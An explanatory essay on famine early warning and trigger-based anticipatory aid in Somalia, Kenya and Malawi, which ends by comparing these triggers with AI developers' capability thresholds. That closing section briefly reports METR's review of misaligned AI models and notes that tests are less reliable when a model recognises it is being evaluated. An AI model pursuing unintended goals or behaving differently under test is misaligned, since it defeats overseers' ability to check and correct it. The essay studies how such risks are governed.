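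On 14 May, IPC's *Poor rains, rising prices, conflict and flood risk* (2026) warned of a risk of famine in Burhakaba, where more than 37% of young children were acutely malnourished. FSNAU's *2026 Jilaal Impact IPC Analyses Key Findings and Recommendations* (2026) lists three conditions for famine: failed spring rains, continued sharp rises in food prices, and an insufficient increase in aid. Because of the last condition, analysts had to forecast donors' actions as well as the weather.

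The spring rains were poor, but Burhakaba avoided famine. By June the main danger was flooding. A strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, tends to bring heavy rain to East Africa from October to December. FEWS NET's *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026) describes floods like those of 2023 as most likely, but warns that floods as extensive as those of 1997 or 2019 would probably lead to famine because so many people were already malnourished. Such floods could have turned a hunger crisis that had built up over months deadly within weeks.

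In September, IPC's *A new risk of Famine arises* (2026) put 5.1 million people in phase 3 or worse, 50% more than a year earlier, and projected 5.4 million for October to December. It also projected that nearly 26,000 displaced people in Baidoa would be in phase 5, and warned of famine among the town's displaced people if flooding and displacement were worse than expected. Donor funding was declining. According to FSNAU (2026), planned food aid for July to September would reach only 411,500 people, about 8% of those in need, and would fall further by December.

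The government and the UN published these findings on 23 September and called for supplies to be in place before floods cut the roads in October. Anyone who had waited for this warning had a week or two to deliver them. FAO's *Hunger and malnutrition crises persist in Somalia* adds that the Baidoa finding was based on April data, so analysts planned a new assessment for October.

Meanwhile, fighting in and around Baidoa had displaced more than 18,000 people, according to ICRC's *Baidoa communities bear the cost of renewed fighting as El Niño looms* (2026). But the extreme floods did not come. On 25 November analysts withdrew the famine warning for Baidoa, and allAfrica's *Famine Risk Decreases in Baidoa* (2026) reported that they thought such flooding unlikely before the end of the year. IPC's *Millions face high levels of acute food insecurity and malnutrition* (2026) still places the displaced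 people there in phase 4, one step below famine. The national figure fell only to 5.3 million, and analysts expect 1.92 million children to suffer acute malnutrition between July 2026 and June 2027.

### The interruption of FEWS NET

FEWS NET went offline in early 2025, when the Trump administration froze foreign aid. The network had cost about $64 million the year before, according to Michigan Public (2025). Andrew Natsios, a former head of the US aid agency, compared this with the $15 billion a year the United States spent on humanitarian aid. The network cost about 0.4% as much as the aid it helped to direct.

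The network came back online in June 2025. In its relaunch notice, FEWS NET (2025) promised to restore full coverage over the following months and fill the data gaps left by the pause. Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online* reported that the State Department was due to take over the network's management. By September the network was publishing on Somalia again.

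FEWS NET's reporting on Somalia stopped again in summer 2026. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) found no updates on Somalia after July, and a global outlook of 14 August left out Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen. FEWS NET had also published nothing on Gaza since the previous autumn. On 31 August the State Department told NPR that reporting on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen would resume in September.

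The department said that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior US aid official who now runs the advocacy group Refugees International, suspected that the administration did not want its own forecasters documenting the effects of its cuts. The administration had cut aid to all three countries, which is consistent with his suspicion, but also with a simpler decision to stop paying for forecasts about places where the United States no longer sent much food.

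FEWS NET had described the flood danger in June, more than three months before the rains. The second gap then left Somalia without FEWS NET updates during the weeks when agencies could still have moved supplies by road. The IPC analyses continued, but Somalia had lost a second opinion that didn't depend on its government, which matters because governments are often reluctant to admit to a famine. FEWS NET does, however, depend on its American funder.

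### Proving that a famine was averted

No famine followed the warnings of 2017, 2022 or 2026. This could mean that aid worked, that the weather was kinder than feared, or that the danger was smaller than analysts thought. To find out how many people aid saved, researchers would need to compare two numbers:

lives saved = deaths in the drought without aid − deaths in the drought with aid

Surveys can measure how many people died in Somalia in 2022, but not how many would have died without aid. Estimates of excess deaths don't provide that number either, because they compare the drought with a period without drought. Researchers can estimate that baseline because Somalia has had such periods, but they have no record of 2022 without aid. The closest case is 2011, when help was less timely, but aid workers also had less access then.

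Successful aid also makes a crisis look smaller afterwards, because it lowers the death toll. Donors who paid in 2022 have no famine to cite as evidence that the money was needed, while critics can point to the 43,000 people who died despite it.

The events predicted by the two warnings of 2026 did not happen, for very different reasons. In Burhakaba, acute malnutrition among children fell from 37.1% in April to 22.6% in August. FSNAU attributed this largely to more health and nutrition aid and better access to food, while the government and the UN credited both aid and the spring rains. Nobody has separated the effects of aid and rain. Comparing Burhakaba with nearby districts that had similar rain but less aid would be a start, but it would understate the effect of aid because agencies send aid to the worst places first.

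In Baidoa, by contrast, analysts withdrew the warning because the floods had not come, not because of a large response. Food aid was shrinking. A finance minister would be wrong to conclude from the absence of famine in both 2022 and 2026 that most of the $2.38 billion was unnecessary, because the 2022 drought was longer and nobody has yet estimated the deaths in 2026.

It is also hard to tell whether the warnings were too alarming, because analysts described famine in Burhakaba and Baidoa as a "plausible worst-case scenario", which isn't a probability. If they had given each area a 20% chance of famine, one or two cases without famine would be little evidence that the estimate was too high. With fifty such forecasts, researchers could check whether famine followed about ten times, but they would need to account for famines prevented by aid that the forecasts prompted.

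### Better warnings or bigger budgets?

Donors' budgets and politics explain more of the difference between 2022 and 2026 than the quality of the warnings does. In both years, analysts used the same scale, named particular districts and found similar numbers of hungry people (6.5 million in February 2026 and a projected 6.6 million for spring 2023). But overall humanitarian funding fell from $2.38 billion in 2022 to $531 million in 2025. By mid-May 2026, $160 million had arrived, a pace that would bring about $430 million over the year, less than a fifth of the 2022 total. In late August the response was still 70% underfunded, according to allAfrica's *Hunger Crisis Threatens Somalia* (2026).

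The largest funding cut came in January 2026, when the United States, once Somalia's biggest donor, froze nearly all its humanitarian aid after accusing Somali officials of seizing food and destroying a WFP warehouse. Other Western governments also reduced their aid, so this political dispute can't fully explain the drop in funding.

Warnings may have mattered more in 2017 than in 2011. The alert was earlier and blunter, and donors knew what had happened the last time they waited. But aid workers' access to the south had also changed, and four crises in one country are too few to separate the effects of the better alert, the recent famine and the change in access.

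The fall in malnutrition in Burhakaba suggests that a warning can still help agencies direct aid when the total is small. Agencies increased health and nutrition aid there after analysts identified the district as being at risk, even while food aid was shrinking nationally. But the warning couldn't replace the money that donors had withdrawn. The pooled funds of early 2017 avoided part of this problem because donors had paid into them in advance, so the UN could spend the money without waiting for each government to make a new decision.

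## Drought money released on a forecast

Donors waited in 2011 partly because an official who paid early risked blame if no famine came. Anticipatory action, which is aid paid for and delivered based on a forecast, is meant to let officials make that decision before a crisis. Governments and aid agencies agree beforehand on a trigger, a plan for who will do what, and the money to pay for it. When the forecast reaches the trigger, officials only have to confirm that it has. AI capability thresholds are an attempt at something similar.

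Advance agreement matters more for slow disasters than for fast ones, because slow disasters leave time to put off a decision. A donor with six months' warning has plenty of time to consult colleagues abroad, unlike a port official with twenty minutes. In *Managing Famine Risk*, a later study for Chatham House, Bailey writes that the long lead times of famine warnings allow decisive action but also "prevarication, delay and buck-passing".

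### Three schemes that pay on a trigger

Kenya pays households directly, the United Nations pays its own agencies in Somalia, and an African insurer pays governments.

| Scheme | Trigger | Payout | Time to delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme | Satellite images show severe or extreme drought in a sub-county | About $27 a month per household | First payment in December 2016 for drought detected in November |
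| UN framework for Somalia | Analysts project that hunger will pass set levels | $15 million in 2020, $20 million in 2021 | Trigger reached in February 2021, money allocated in April |
| African Risk Capacity | A model estimates that drought has affected enough people | Depends on the cover a government buys | End of the season, once the insurer approves a spending plan |

The Kenyan programme makes regular payments to the poorest households in the dry north, whatever the weather. To reach others during droughts, the government registered all 374,806 households in four counties, ranked them by wealth and opened bank accounts for most of them. Fitzgibbon (2016), who advised the country's drought authority on the trigger for these payments, describes it in *Shock-responsive social protection in practice*. Satellite images update the Vegetation Condition Index, a measure of how green the land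 is, every ten days. When a sub-county reaches "severe" drought, the programme covers 50% of its households, starting with the poorest, and at "extreme" it covers 75%. Payments stop when the vegetation recovers.

The index measures drought that has already begun rather than forecasting the weather, but it gives early warning of harm, because pasture dries out before animals die and families run out of food. From fourteen years of images, officials estimated that at least four of the 22 sub-counties would reach severe drought in an average year and that the extra payments would cost $6–7 million a year. This allowed them to debate the budget before a drought began.

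Once officials decide to pay, the money can reach people's accounts within about two weeks. Oxford Policy Management's *Emergency payments deep dive study*, an evaluation of the programme, covers the 2016–17 drought. The index showed severe drought in November, and the first emergency payment went out on 23 December, seven weeks before the government declared a national drought emergency. By May the programme had paid about $8.4 million to 97,922 households.

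The Somali framework depends on the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), which donors pay into in advance. The trigger has two parts, according to the Anticipation Hub, an information service on this kind of aid. Analysts must project that more than 20% of the population will be in IPC phase 3 or worse. They must also project either that this share will rise by a further 5% or that more than 2.5% of people will be in phase 4 or worse. The second part is useful because a fixed level alone is a poor guide in a country that is nearly always in crisis, as Somalia's malnutrition figures showed in 2010. But the phase 4 test is also a fixed level, so the trigger could stay on throughout a long emergency.

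In June 2020, analysts projected that 22% of Somalis would be in phase 3 or worse, and CERF released $15 million. The trigger was reached again in February 2021, at the start of the drought that brought Somalia close to famine in 2022. CERF allocated $20 million to seven UN agencies that April, according to PreventionWeb. The allocation came a year before analysts warned of famine, though it took two months to release money that donors had already paid in. CERF reports that the agencies and their partners used it to provide 661,166 people with aid including food, water and health care.

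The framework's trigger relied on projections from FSNAU and FEWS NET. It lost one of these two sources when the United States took FEWS NET offline in 2025, and again when FEWS NET's Somalia reports stopped in 2026. An agreement to act on a forecast therefore depends on continued funding for the forecasters.

African Risk Capacity is an agency of the African Union with its own insurance company. A government adapts the agency's computer model to its own crops and climate, uses it to simulate past droughts, and chooses how much cover to buy. The government must also have a peer-reviewed contingency plan, and African Risk Capacity audits how the government spends any payout. After a bad season, the model uses satellite measurements of rainfall to estimate how many people the drought has affected, and the insurer pays if the number is high enough. The payout comes at the end of the season,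 as Capacity4dev, a European Commission website, notes of the policies in Malawi and Zambia. This is late for families who ran short of food mid-season, but it can still be earlier than an international appeal.

### When acting early pays

Whether to act early depends on the chance of a crisis and on two sums of money. Let *C* be the cost of acting early, *L* the later loss that early action prevents, and *p* the probability of the crisis. A donor who acts early pays *C* for certain. One who waits pays *L* if the crisis comes and nothing if it doesn't, which is *pL* on average. Acting early is cheaper when *C* is less than *pL*, or:

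*p* > *C* / *L*

This is the cost-loss rule. Bailey cites estimates that Courtenay Cabot Venton and colleagues made for the British government in 2012. In Wajir, a district of northern Kenya, early action against one drought would cost $85 million and a late emergency response $257 million. In southern Ethiopia, the figures were $209 million and $1,614 million. Early action meant buying food in advance and helping herders, for instance by buying some of their animals before they lost weight and feeding and treating the rest.

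In Wajir, early action costs $85 million, and waiting costs $257 million if a crisis comes, so donors should act early once the chance of a crisis is above about 33%. In southern Ethiopia, the costs are $209 million and $1,614 million, which puts the threshold at about 13%. If forecasters put the chance at 25% in both places, donors should act early in Ethiopia and wait in Wajir. Waiting in Ethiopia would cost $404 million on average, nearly twice as much as acting early. In Wajir it would cost $64 million on average, which is less than the $85 million for early action.

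Bailey also expresses this result as the number of times donors could fund early action for the cost of one emergency response, which is three in Wajir and about eight in southern Ethiopia. Donors can therefore afford to act on a false alarm.

These thresholds assume that early action prevents the whole later cost, which is optimistic. If it prevented only half, the thresholds would double to about 66% in Wajir and 26% in southern Ethiopia. If it prevented less than a third in Wajir, early action would never pay for itself there. In southern Ethiopia, early action would cost 19% as much as emergency response over twenty years with a drought every five years, compared with 13% for a single drought. But the figures include only money, and placing any value on the lives that early action saves would lower the thresholds, probably by a lot.

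The rule also requires a probability, which famine analysts often don't give. A "plausible worst-case scenario" could have a 5% chance or a 40% chance, and in southern Ethiopia the decision to pay depends on which it is. With a trigger such as Kenya's, officials can look up how often a reading at that level has led to serious hunger in the past.

### How the insurance model missed Malawi's drought

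In 2015 Malawi paid the insurer African Risk Capacity a $4.7 million premium for the coming farming season, according to Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds*. A strong El Niño then brought severe drought. The government declared an emergency in April 2016, and in May it estimated that 6.5 million people needed food aid. But the insurer's model estimated that the drought had affected few people, so Malawi was due no payout.

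African Risk Capacity (2016) traced the error to one assumption in the model, that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to ripen. The satellite rainfall data were sound, since they agreed with rain gauges on the ground. But when the insurer and Malawian researchers surveyed households, they found that many farmers had switched to a variety that takes 90 days. The timing of that season's rain was especially bad for the faster maize, while the slower kind survived, so the model overestimated the harvest.

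The insurer corrected the assumption and issued an amended policy, under which Malawi was due about $8.1 million, or about $1.25 for each person in need. It announced this on 14 November 2016, seven months after the government declared an emergency, and still had to approve a spending plan before paying.

The charity ActionAid blamed defects in the model, the data and the process. Its report *The wrong model for resilience* calls the policy an experiment that failed Malawi. The insurer rejected these findings and said it had worked closely with Malawian experts to adapt the model, VOA reported. It also maintained that the underlying model was robust. That may be true, but it does little to help a government that bought the policy to get money quickly in a drought.

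This kind of failure is hard to notice because a model that misses a drought gives the same result as it would in a good year. In Malawi the error came to light because the government had its own count of hungry people. A country with weaker statistics might never have found it. Even in Malawi, the payout came only after months of dispute, which the policy was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Paying before the flood and after it

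The savings in Wajir and Ethiopia are estimates made before the event. To find out whether early money helps, researchers have to compare people who received it with similar people who didn't, and few have done so. A review of 900 studies of humanitarian programmes found only 31 that measured impact, and eight of those dealt with emergency response. Most recent studies of early payments are about floods.

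In one of the largest examples, in July 2020, WFP sent cash by mobile phone to 23,434 very poor households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. Each received 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage trigger. On 4 July, the forecast gave a better than even chance of an unusually high flow lasting three days, and staff began phoning households to check their details. On 11 July, the forecast water level passed a second threshold, and WFP committed the money. More than half the households received it on 14 July, three days before the river was due to peak at the main gauge. After the 2019 floods, similar help arrived 100 days after the peak.

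WFP had time to contract only one payment company, bKash, so it left out households on its lists that had no working bKash account. Pople and colleagues used the excluded households as a non-random comparison group and interviewed 9,038 households by phone ten to twelve weeks later.

Among households with children, about 84% of recipients said the children had eaten at least three meals the day before, compared with 80% of the comparison group. Recipients rated their lives at 2.4 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.0, and had lost somewhat fewer animals and crops. They had also prepared more, with about 21% moving livestock to safety, compared with 17%. In a second survey, about 11% of recipients recalled that an adult had gone a whole day without food during the flood, compared with 29% of the comparison group. This is the most striking result but one of the less reliable, because people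 were remembering events from five months earlier.

After three months, the researchers found no clear effect on adults' diets, borrowing, money from relatives or hours of paid work. After five months, adults in recipient households were eating better than those in the comparison group, but the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared. The researchers also could not show that getting the cash a day or two earlier made a difference.

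The comparison is imperfect because people with a working account may be better organised in ways a survey doesn't record, and recipients had slightly more schooling. Among people with no schooling, the main gains in welfare remained, but the effects on preparation and lost property were no longer statistically clear. The payment may also have worked partly as a warning, since only 60% of the comparison group had heard that a flood was coming. If so, a text message might have achieved some of the same effect at almost no cost.

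More importantly, the study compares early cash with no cash, so it can't show that cash before a flood is better than the same cash after it. Christian and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this with a randomised trial in Bangladesh and Nepal, where some households received cash within days of a flood and others received the same amount months later. Fast payment led to overall gains in food security and mental well-being, so it did more than deliver the same benefit sooner. Some of the researchers work for WFP, which ran the programme, but random assignment leaves less room for bias than most evaluation methods do.

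Even this trial didn't test paying people before the harm. WFP had prepared to give $117 each to 12,500 households in Nepal, and it reports that the forecast reached the trigger three days before severe flooding in October 2022. But according to the World Bank's documentation of the data, the early group received its money right after the flood peaked. The trial is good evidence for paying quickly but provides little evidence about paying on a forecast.

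*Acting before disaster strikes* (Burke, Balana and Clingain, 2023) describes a study in an area of armed conflict in north-eastern Nigeria that randomised whether households received cash before or after a flood. The International Rescue Committee's summary of the same title reports that both groups had much better food security than before the transfers. That supports giving cash, but it doesn't show that the earlier payment did more good.

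The evidence for drought is weaker still. Oxford Policy Management found that Kenyan recipients valued the emergency payments and mostly thought them timely, but that the effect on each household was modest. Families spent the money on food and other basic needs, and it did not prevent heavy livestock losses. These findings come mainly from interviews, without a comparison group. River floods in Bangladesh are also unusually easy to forecast. A forecast there has to be right for only a few days, while a drought forecast has to be right for months, so more of the early drought money will go to places where no crisis follows.

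### Phased plans and no-regret measures

Forecasts are least certain early in a drought, when there is most time to act. Bailey's phased plan, proposed after the Somali famine, therefore starts with cheap measures and adds expensive ones as the chance of a crisis rises. Under the plan, donors promise the money for the later measures in advance.

The cost-loss rule shows which measures belong in which phase, with one addition. Some measures are useful even if the drought never comes. A repaired well still gives water in a wet year, and cash still feeds a poor family. If *B* is the value of a measure in a year without a crisis, it is worth taking when:

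*p* > (*C* − *B*) / (*L* − *B*)

The threshold falls as *B* grows, and it is zero once *B* is at least as large as *C*. The measure is then worth taking whatever the forecast, which makes it a no-regret measure in the strict sense. Kenya's drought authority uses the phrase more loosely. A presentation by Oduor, in *Investing in Systems for Managing Risks Building Resilience and Reducing Vulnerability*, defines a no-regrets response as one that prevents an emergency quickly, even if it is less precise.

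The following plan uses made-up figures for one district.

| Phase | Chance of crisis | Measure | Cost | Value without a crisis | Loss prevented | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast of poor rains | 15% | Repair wells, vaccinate animals | $2m | $1.5m | $10m | 6% |
| First rains fail | 40% | Buy animals while they are healthy | $10m | 0 | $30m | 33% |
| Second rains fail | 75% | Full food and cash aid | $50m | 0 | $70m | 71% |

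A donor asked to commit all $62 million at the first forecast would probably refuse. If the money is released in phases, the donor at first risks only $2 million on a 15% chance, and most of that pays for something useful anyway.

Each measure also has to arrive while it can still work. Bailey describes agencies in the Horn of Africa that delivered fodder when the pasture was already recovering, or seeds after the rains had passed. He recommends planning with a crisis calendar, which shows when each kind of help is useful and how long it takes to deliver. If seeds take two months to deliver and farmers sow in April, the agency has to order them by the beginning of February, even if the forecast is uncertain. Agencies can also shorten the wait by buying supplies before they know exactly where they will need them. WFP used a fund for advance purchases to set up a supply line to the Sahel six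 months before the food crisis there peaked in 2012.

The two-stage trigger in Bangladesh was a small phased plan. WFP could phone households on a weaker forecast because the calls cost little and would still have been useful for the next flood if this one had not come. Kenya's household register, a larger example, was expensive to set up, but each additional payment now costs almost nothing to deliver.

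Ethiopia's national programme gives food and cash to about 7.6 million people and responds to crises in two phases. Officials can first draw on a contingency fund of up to 20% of the programme's budget, and then on a larger reserve. In 2011 the programme helped keep households from destitution, but money from the larger reserve was released slowly, so a second phase needs a trigger as firm as the first phase's.

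### Scale, faulty triggers and chronic need

The sums involved are still small. By November 2025, CERF had committed $124.7 million to anticipatory action through 25 frameworks covering about 5.6 million people in 20 countries, or about $22 a person (CERF, 2025). CERF provided around half of the world's pre-arranged money for this purpose in 2024, so the global total is probably not much more than $250 million, compared with $1.4 billion for Somalia's 2025 humanitarian appeal alone.

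Somalia's latest drought shows the imbalance. In November 2025, as forecasts pointed to poor rains, CERF released $10 million to help 600,000 people (CERF, 2025). By February, 6.5 million people were in phase 3 or worse. Other schemes were smaller. The Climate Centre's *Somali Red Crescent activates early action protocol for ‘spreading drought’* (2025) describes a plan worth nearly 400,000 Swiss francs for 30,000 people. The Anticipation Hub's *WAHAFA partners provide cash and other anticipatory support ahead of drought* reports a release of 300,000 euros in Somaliland for work lasting until April 2026.

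Supporters can fairly reply that pilots have to start small, and that working through an existing programme can reach far more people. Kenya did this in 2015, when it sent emergency payments to more than 207,000 additional households. But early action on this scale can't replace the aid that donors have withdrawn since 2022, so it would be a mistake to judge the method by whether Somalia still needed an appeal.

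Malawi's trigger went wrong, and some Kenyan officials doubt theirs too. They told Oxford Policy Management that satellite data might show a thorny shrub that animals can't eat as good pasture, though the programme's managers say the index can distinguish the two. Others objected that the index leaves out prices and incomes. Fitzgibbon replies that a single objective measure is enough to start early action and keeps political influence out of the decision. The programme has still allowed officials some judgement. When sub-counties just outside the severe zone were suffering as badly as those inside it, officials tried moving some of the payments to them.

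The best approach is to let a trigger start payments, but never to treat an unmet trigger as proof that people need no help. Officials should keep the power to pay when other evidence shows a crisis, and should check the model's assumptions every season. This discretion would bring back some of the political argument that triggers are meant to avoid, but only when the trigger has not already released the money.

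The third objection is that money held for forecasts could instead go to people who are poor every year. In Kenya, regular payments did more for each household than emergency ones. Families who could count on the money ate better, spent more on education and found it easier to borrow, and some bought animals or started small businesses. Households that got emergency payments were also less poor on average. CERF faces a similar choice, because a dollar it releases on a forecast cannot be spent on an emergency that has already begun.

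Pople and colleagues point out that cash sent ahead of a flood that never comes still goes to poor families, so it is hardly wasted. The sums in Kenya also suggest that regular and emergency payments need not compete much for money. Paying 100,000 households $27 a month costs about $32 million a year, and the emergency payments were expected to add $6–7 million. Ending the emergency payments would fund regular payments for about a fifth more households, but would leave many more families than that without help in a severe drought.

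A more serious problem in Kenya is that the money may not arrive at all. In 2016 Fitzgibbon noted that the programme still had no guaranteed source of finance for its emergency payments. A decade later, even the regular payments, which need no forecast or trigger, are late. On 13 July 2026, the drought authority announced that it had credited the money for February through June to 133,484 households in eight counties (Adhiambo, 2026, *State disburses Sh1.8bn to 133,000 to vulnerable families in eight ASAL counties*). Some of this money, which is meant to spare families from selling their livestock during dry spells, came about five months late.

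## AI capability thresholds and reporting laws as warning systems

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have adopted their own triggers, called capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Developers test models before release and, increasingly, during training. If the tests suggest a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, the company is supposed to have certain protections in place before going further. As with Kenya's drought index, the aim is to decide on the response before anyone has a reason to delay it.

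The current frameworks of the three leading developers are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers models from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The companies wrote all three voluntarily.

| Link in the chain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Help with chemical and biological weapons, capacity for sabotage, automated research | Help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, stealth |
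| Thresholds | One for each of four dangers | High and Critical | Tracked and critical levels, with an alert threshold just below each critical level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| What must follow | A published risk assessment; delay only under certain competitive conditions | Safeguards before release at High; a halt to development at Critical until safeguard standards exist | Safeguards that bring the risk down to a level Google accepts |
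| Who can check | Outside reviewers, compulsory only in some cases | Outside testers, when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible | Outside parties, where Google considers it appropriate |

### What the companies measure

Under OpenAI's thresholds for hacking, for example, a model is rated High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. One way to reach Critical is to be able, without human help, to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results and can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. OpenAI treats each result as a lower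 bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model.

Google sets its alert thresholds with a margin, so that alerts are meant to go off when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. All these measurements are less reliable when a model identifies its situation as a possible test.

Thresholds like these measure the hazard instead of the harm, so they can in principle give warning before anyone gets hurt. The exception is automated AI research, where the companies partly measure effects. OpenAI lists a leading and a lagging indicator for its Critical level of self-improvement. The leading indicator is a superhuman research agent. The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Three months at that pace would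 already amount to fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate.

Anthropic has a similar problem. It counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, to two years' progress in one, plausibly because of automation. If models normally improve as much in a year as they would from a ninefold increase in computing, a year at double speed would match an 81-fold increase (9²). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only keep progress from slowing. The company concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

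OpenAI's choice of dangers excludes most slow harm. It tracks a danger only if the harm would be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because persuasion did not meet these criteria and, in OpenAI's view, needed solutions from society as a whole. Google still has a critical level for harmful manipulation but calls it exploratory, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Tests of single models are also poorly suited to detecting harm that comes from many ordinary systems at once.

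### Who decides, and what has to follow

In all three companies, the people who measure the danger work for the people who decide how to respond. Japan's Meteorological Agency loses nothing when a town evacuates, but an AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival. The companies also have more discretion than a drought official who only has to confirm a satellite reading, because they judge whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

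Google's alert thresholds show why this discretion matters. When a model reaches one, experts assess how close it is to the critical level, and Google draws up a response plan. If they find that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This makes sense if the threshold triggers too early, but a company under commercial pressure could also use it to avoid acting on a valid warning. Google can also accept weaker security than its framework recommends if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because it matches how rivals protect similar models.

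OpenAI's rule is the strictest as written, because the company should stop further development when a model reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The rule was first tested in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra, and would slow its development (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI said it had paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Its largest planned run of that type was still on hold.

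On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the threshold, and it judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The company had restarted a large training run four days earlier.

OpenAI acted on a danger it could not rule out, much as Japan now assumes the largest possible earthquake until better data arrive. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But the halt was partial, because smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. In 2025, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but on 18 August it still described a revision as future work. Outsiders could read a list of Astra's safeguards but had no Critical standard written in advance to compare it with.

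### How the commitments have changed

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The third version, in February 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

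Anthropic still commits to delaying its most capable models in two situations: when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, and when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have good safety measures, which it must then match. It makes no firm commitment for a close race in which at least one rival is careless, although its own argument describes that case and a binding rule would matter most there. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing outside those two situations.

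*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped devise responsible scaling policies in 2023, says they were originally meant partly to make developers work urgently on safeguards, because the next model would have to wait for them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse. Both points are fair, but a threshold has to trigger a specified action, and many of Anthropic's now mainly trigger analysis.

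The policy's change log also records smaller changes:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments after up to six months of accumulated improvements, instead of three | Looser |
| October 2024 | Fixed testing rules, such as a sixfold safety buffer, replaced with general requirements | Looser |
| May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders left out of the security standard then meant for more dangerous models | Looser |
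| April 2026 | The trust that oversees the company can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser |

Anthropic gave a practical reason for each loosening. It said, for example, that the three-month schedule had led teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests. That may well be true, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a rule didn't work or was inconvenient.

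OpenAI once said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). In 2025 it removed the low and medium levels from its Preparedness Framework because they had played no part in its decisions. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so this change is smaller than it sounds. A greater weakness is that the new framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. For this reason, the online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

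*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest version, is mostly stricter than the previous one. It adds tracked levels for harm that is significant but not severe, and recommends better security for models that could help with weapons, hacking or manipulation. The new security standard covers threats from insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

Yet all three companies now make some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must say publicly that it is doing so, stay more protective than the other developer and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google considers a release more acceptable if similar models with few safeguards are already available. One careless developer could therefore lead several others to weaken their protections.

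### Outside checks and METR's review

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must get an outside review if the trust that oversees the company requests one, though that review may be private. It must also get one if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Reviewers may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, that places assessors from four outside organisations inside the company. Google commissioned independent tests for its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

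On 20 October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of one part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to how Anthropic had trained the models to behave well.

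METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. METR had also seen examples left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review supports a finding of low risk in July 2026, but that finding depends on the models' limited ability and will expire as they improve, so it is little guide to the models of 2027. A method that might miss a high risk also can't establish that the risk is low. The insurance model that missed Malawi's drought, for example, indicated a good year. METR helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and is one of the groups now working inside OpenAI, so it is not a complete outsider. But its reading of the withheld examples shows why outside reviewers need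 more than the public version.

### What the laws require

Laws now require AI developers to tell governments about some dangers. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, compares the state rules, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the newest one.
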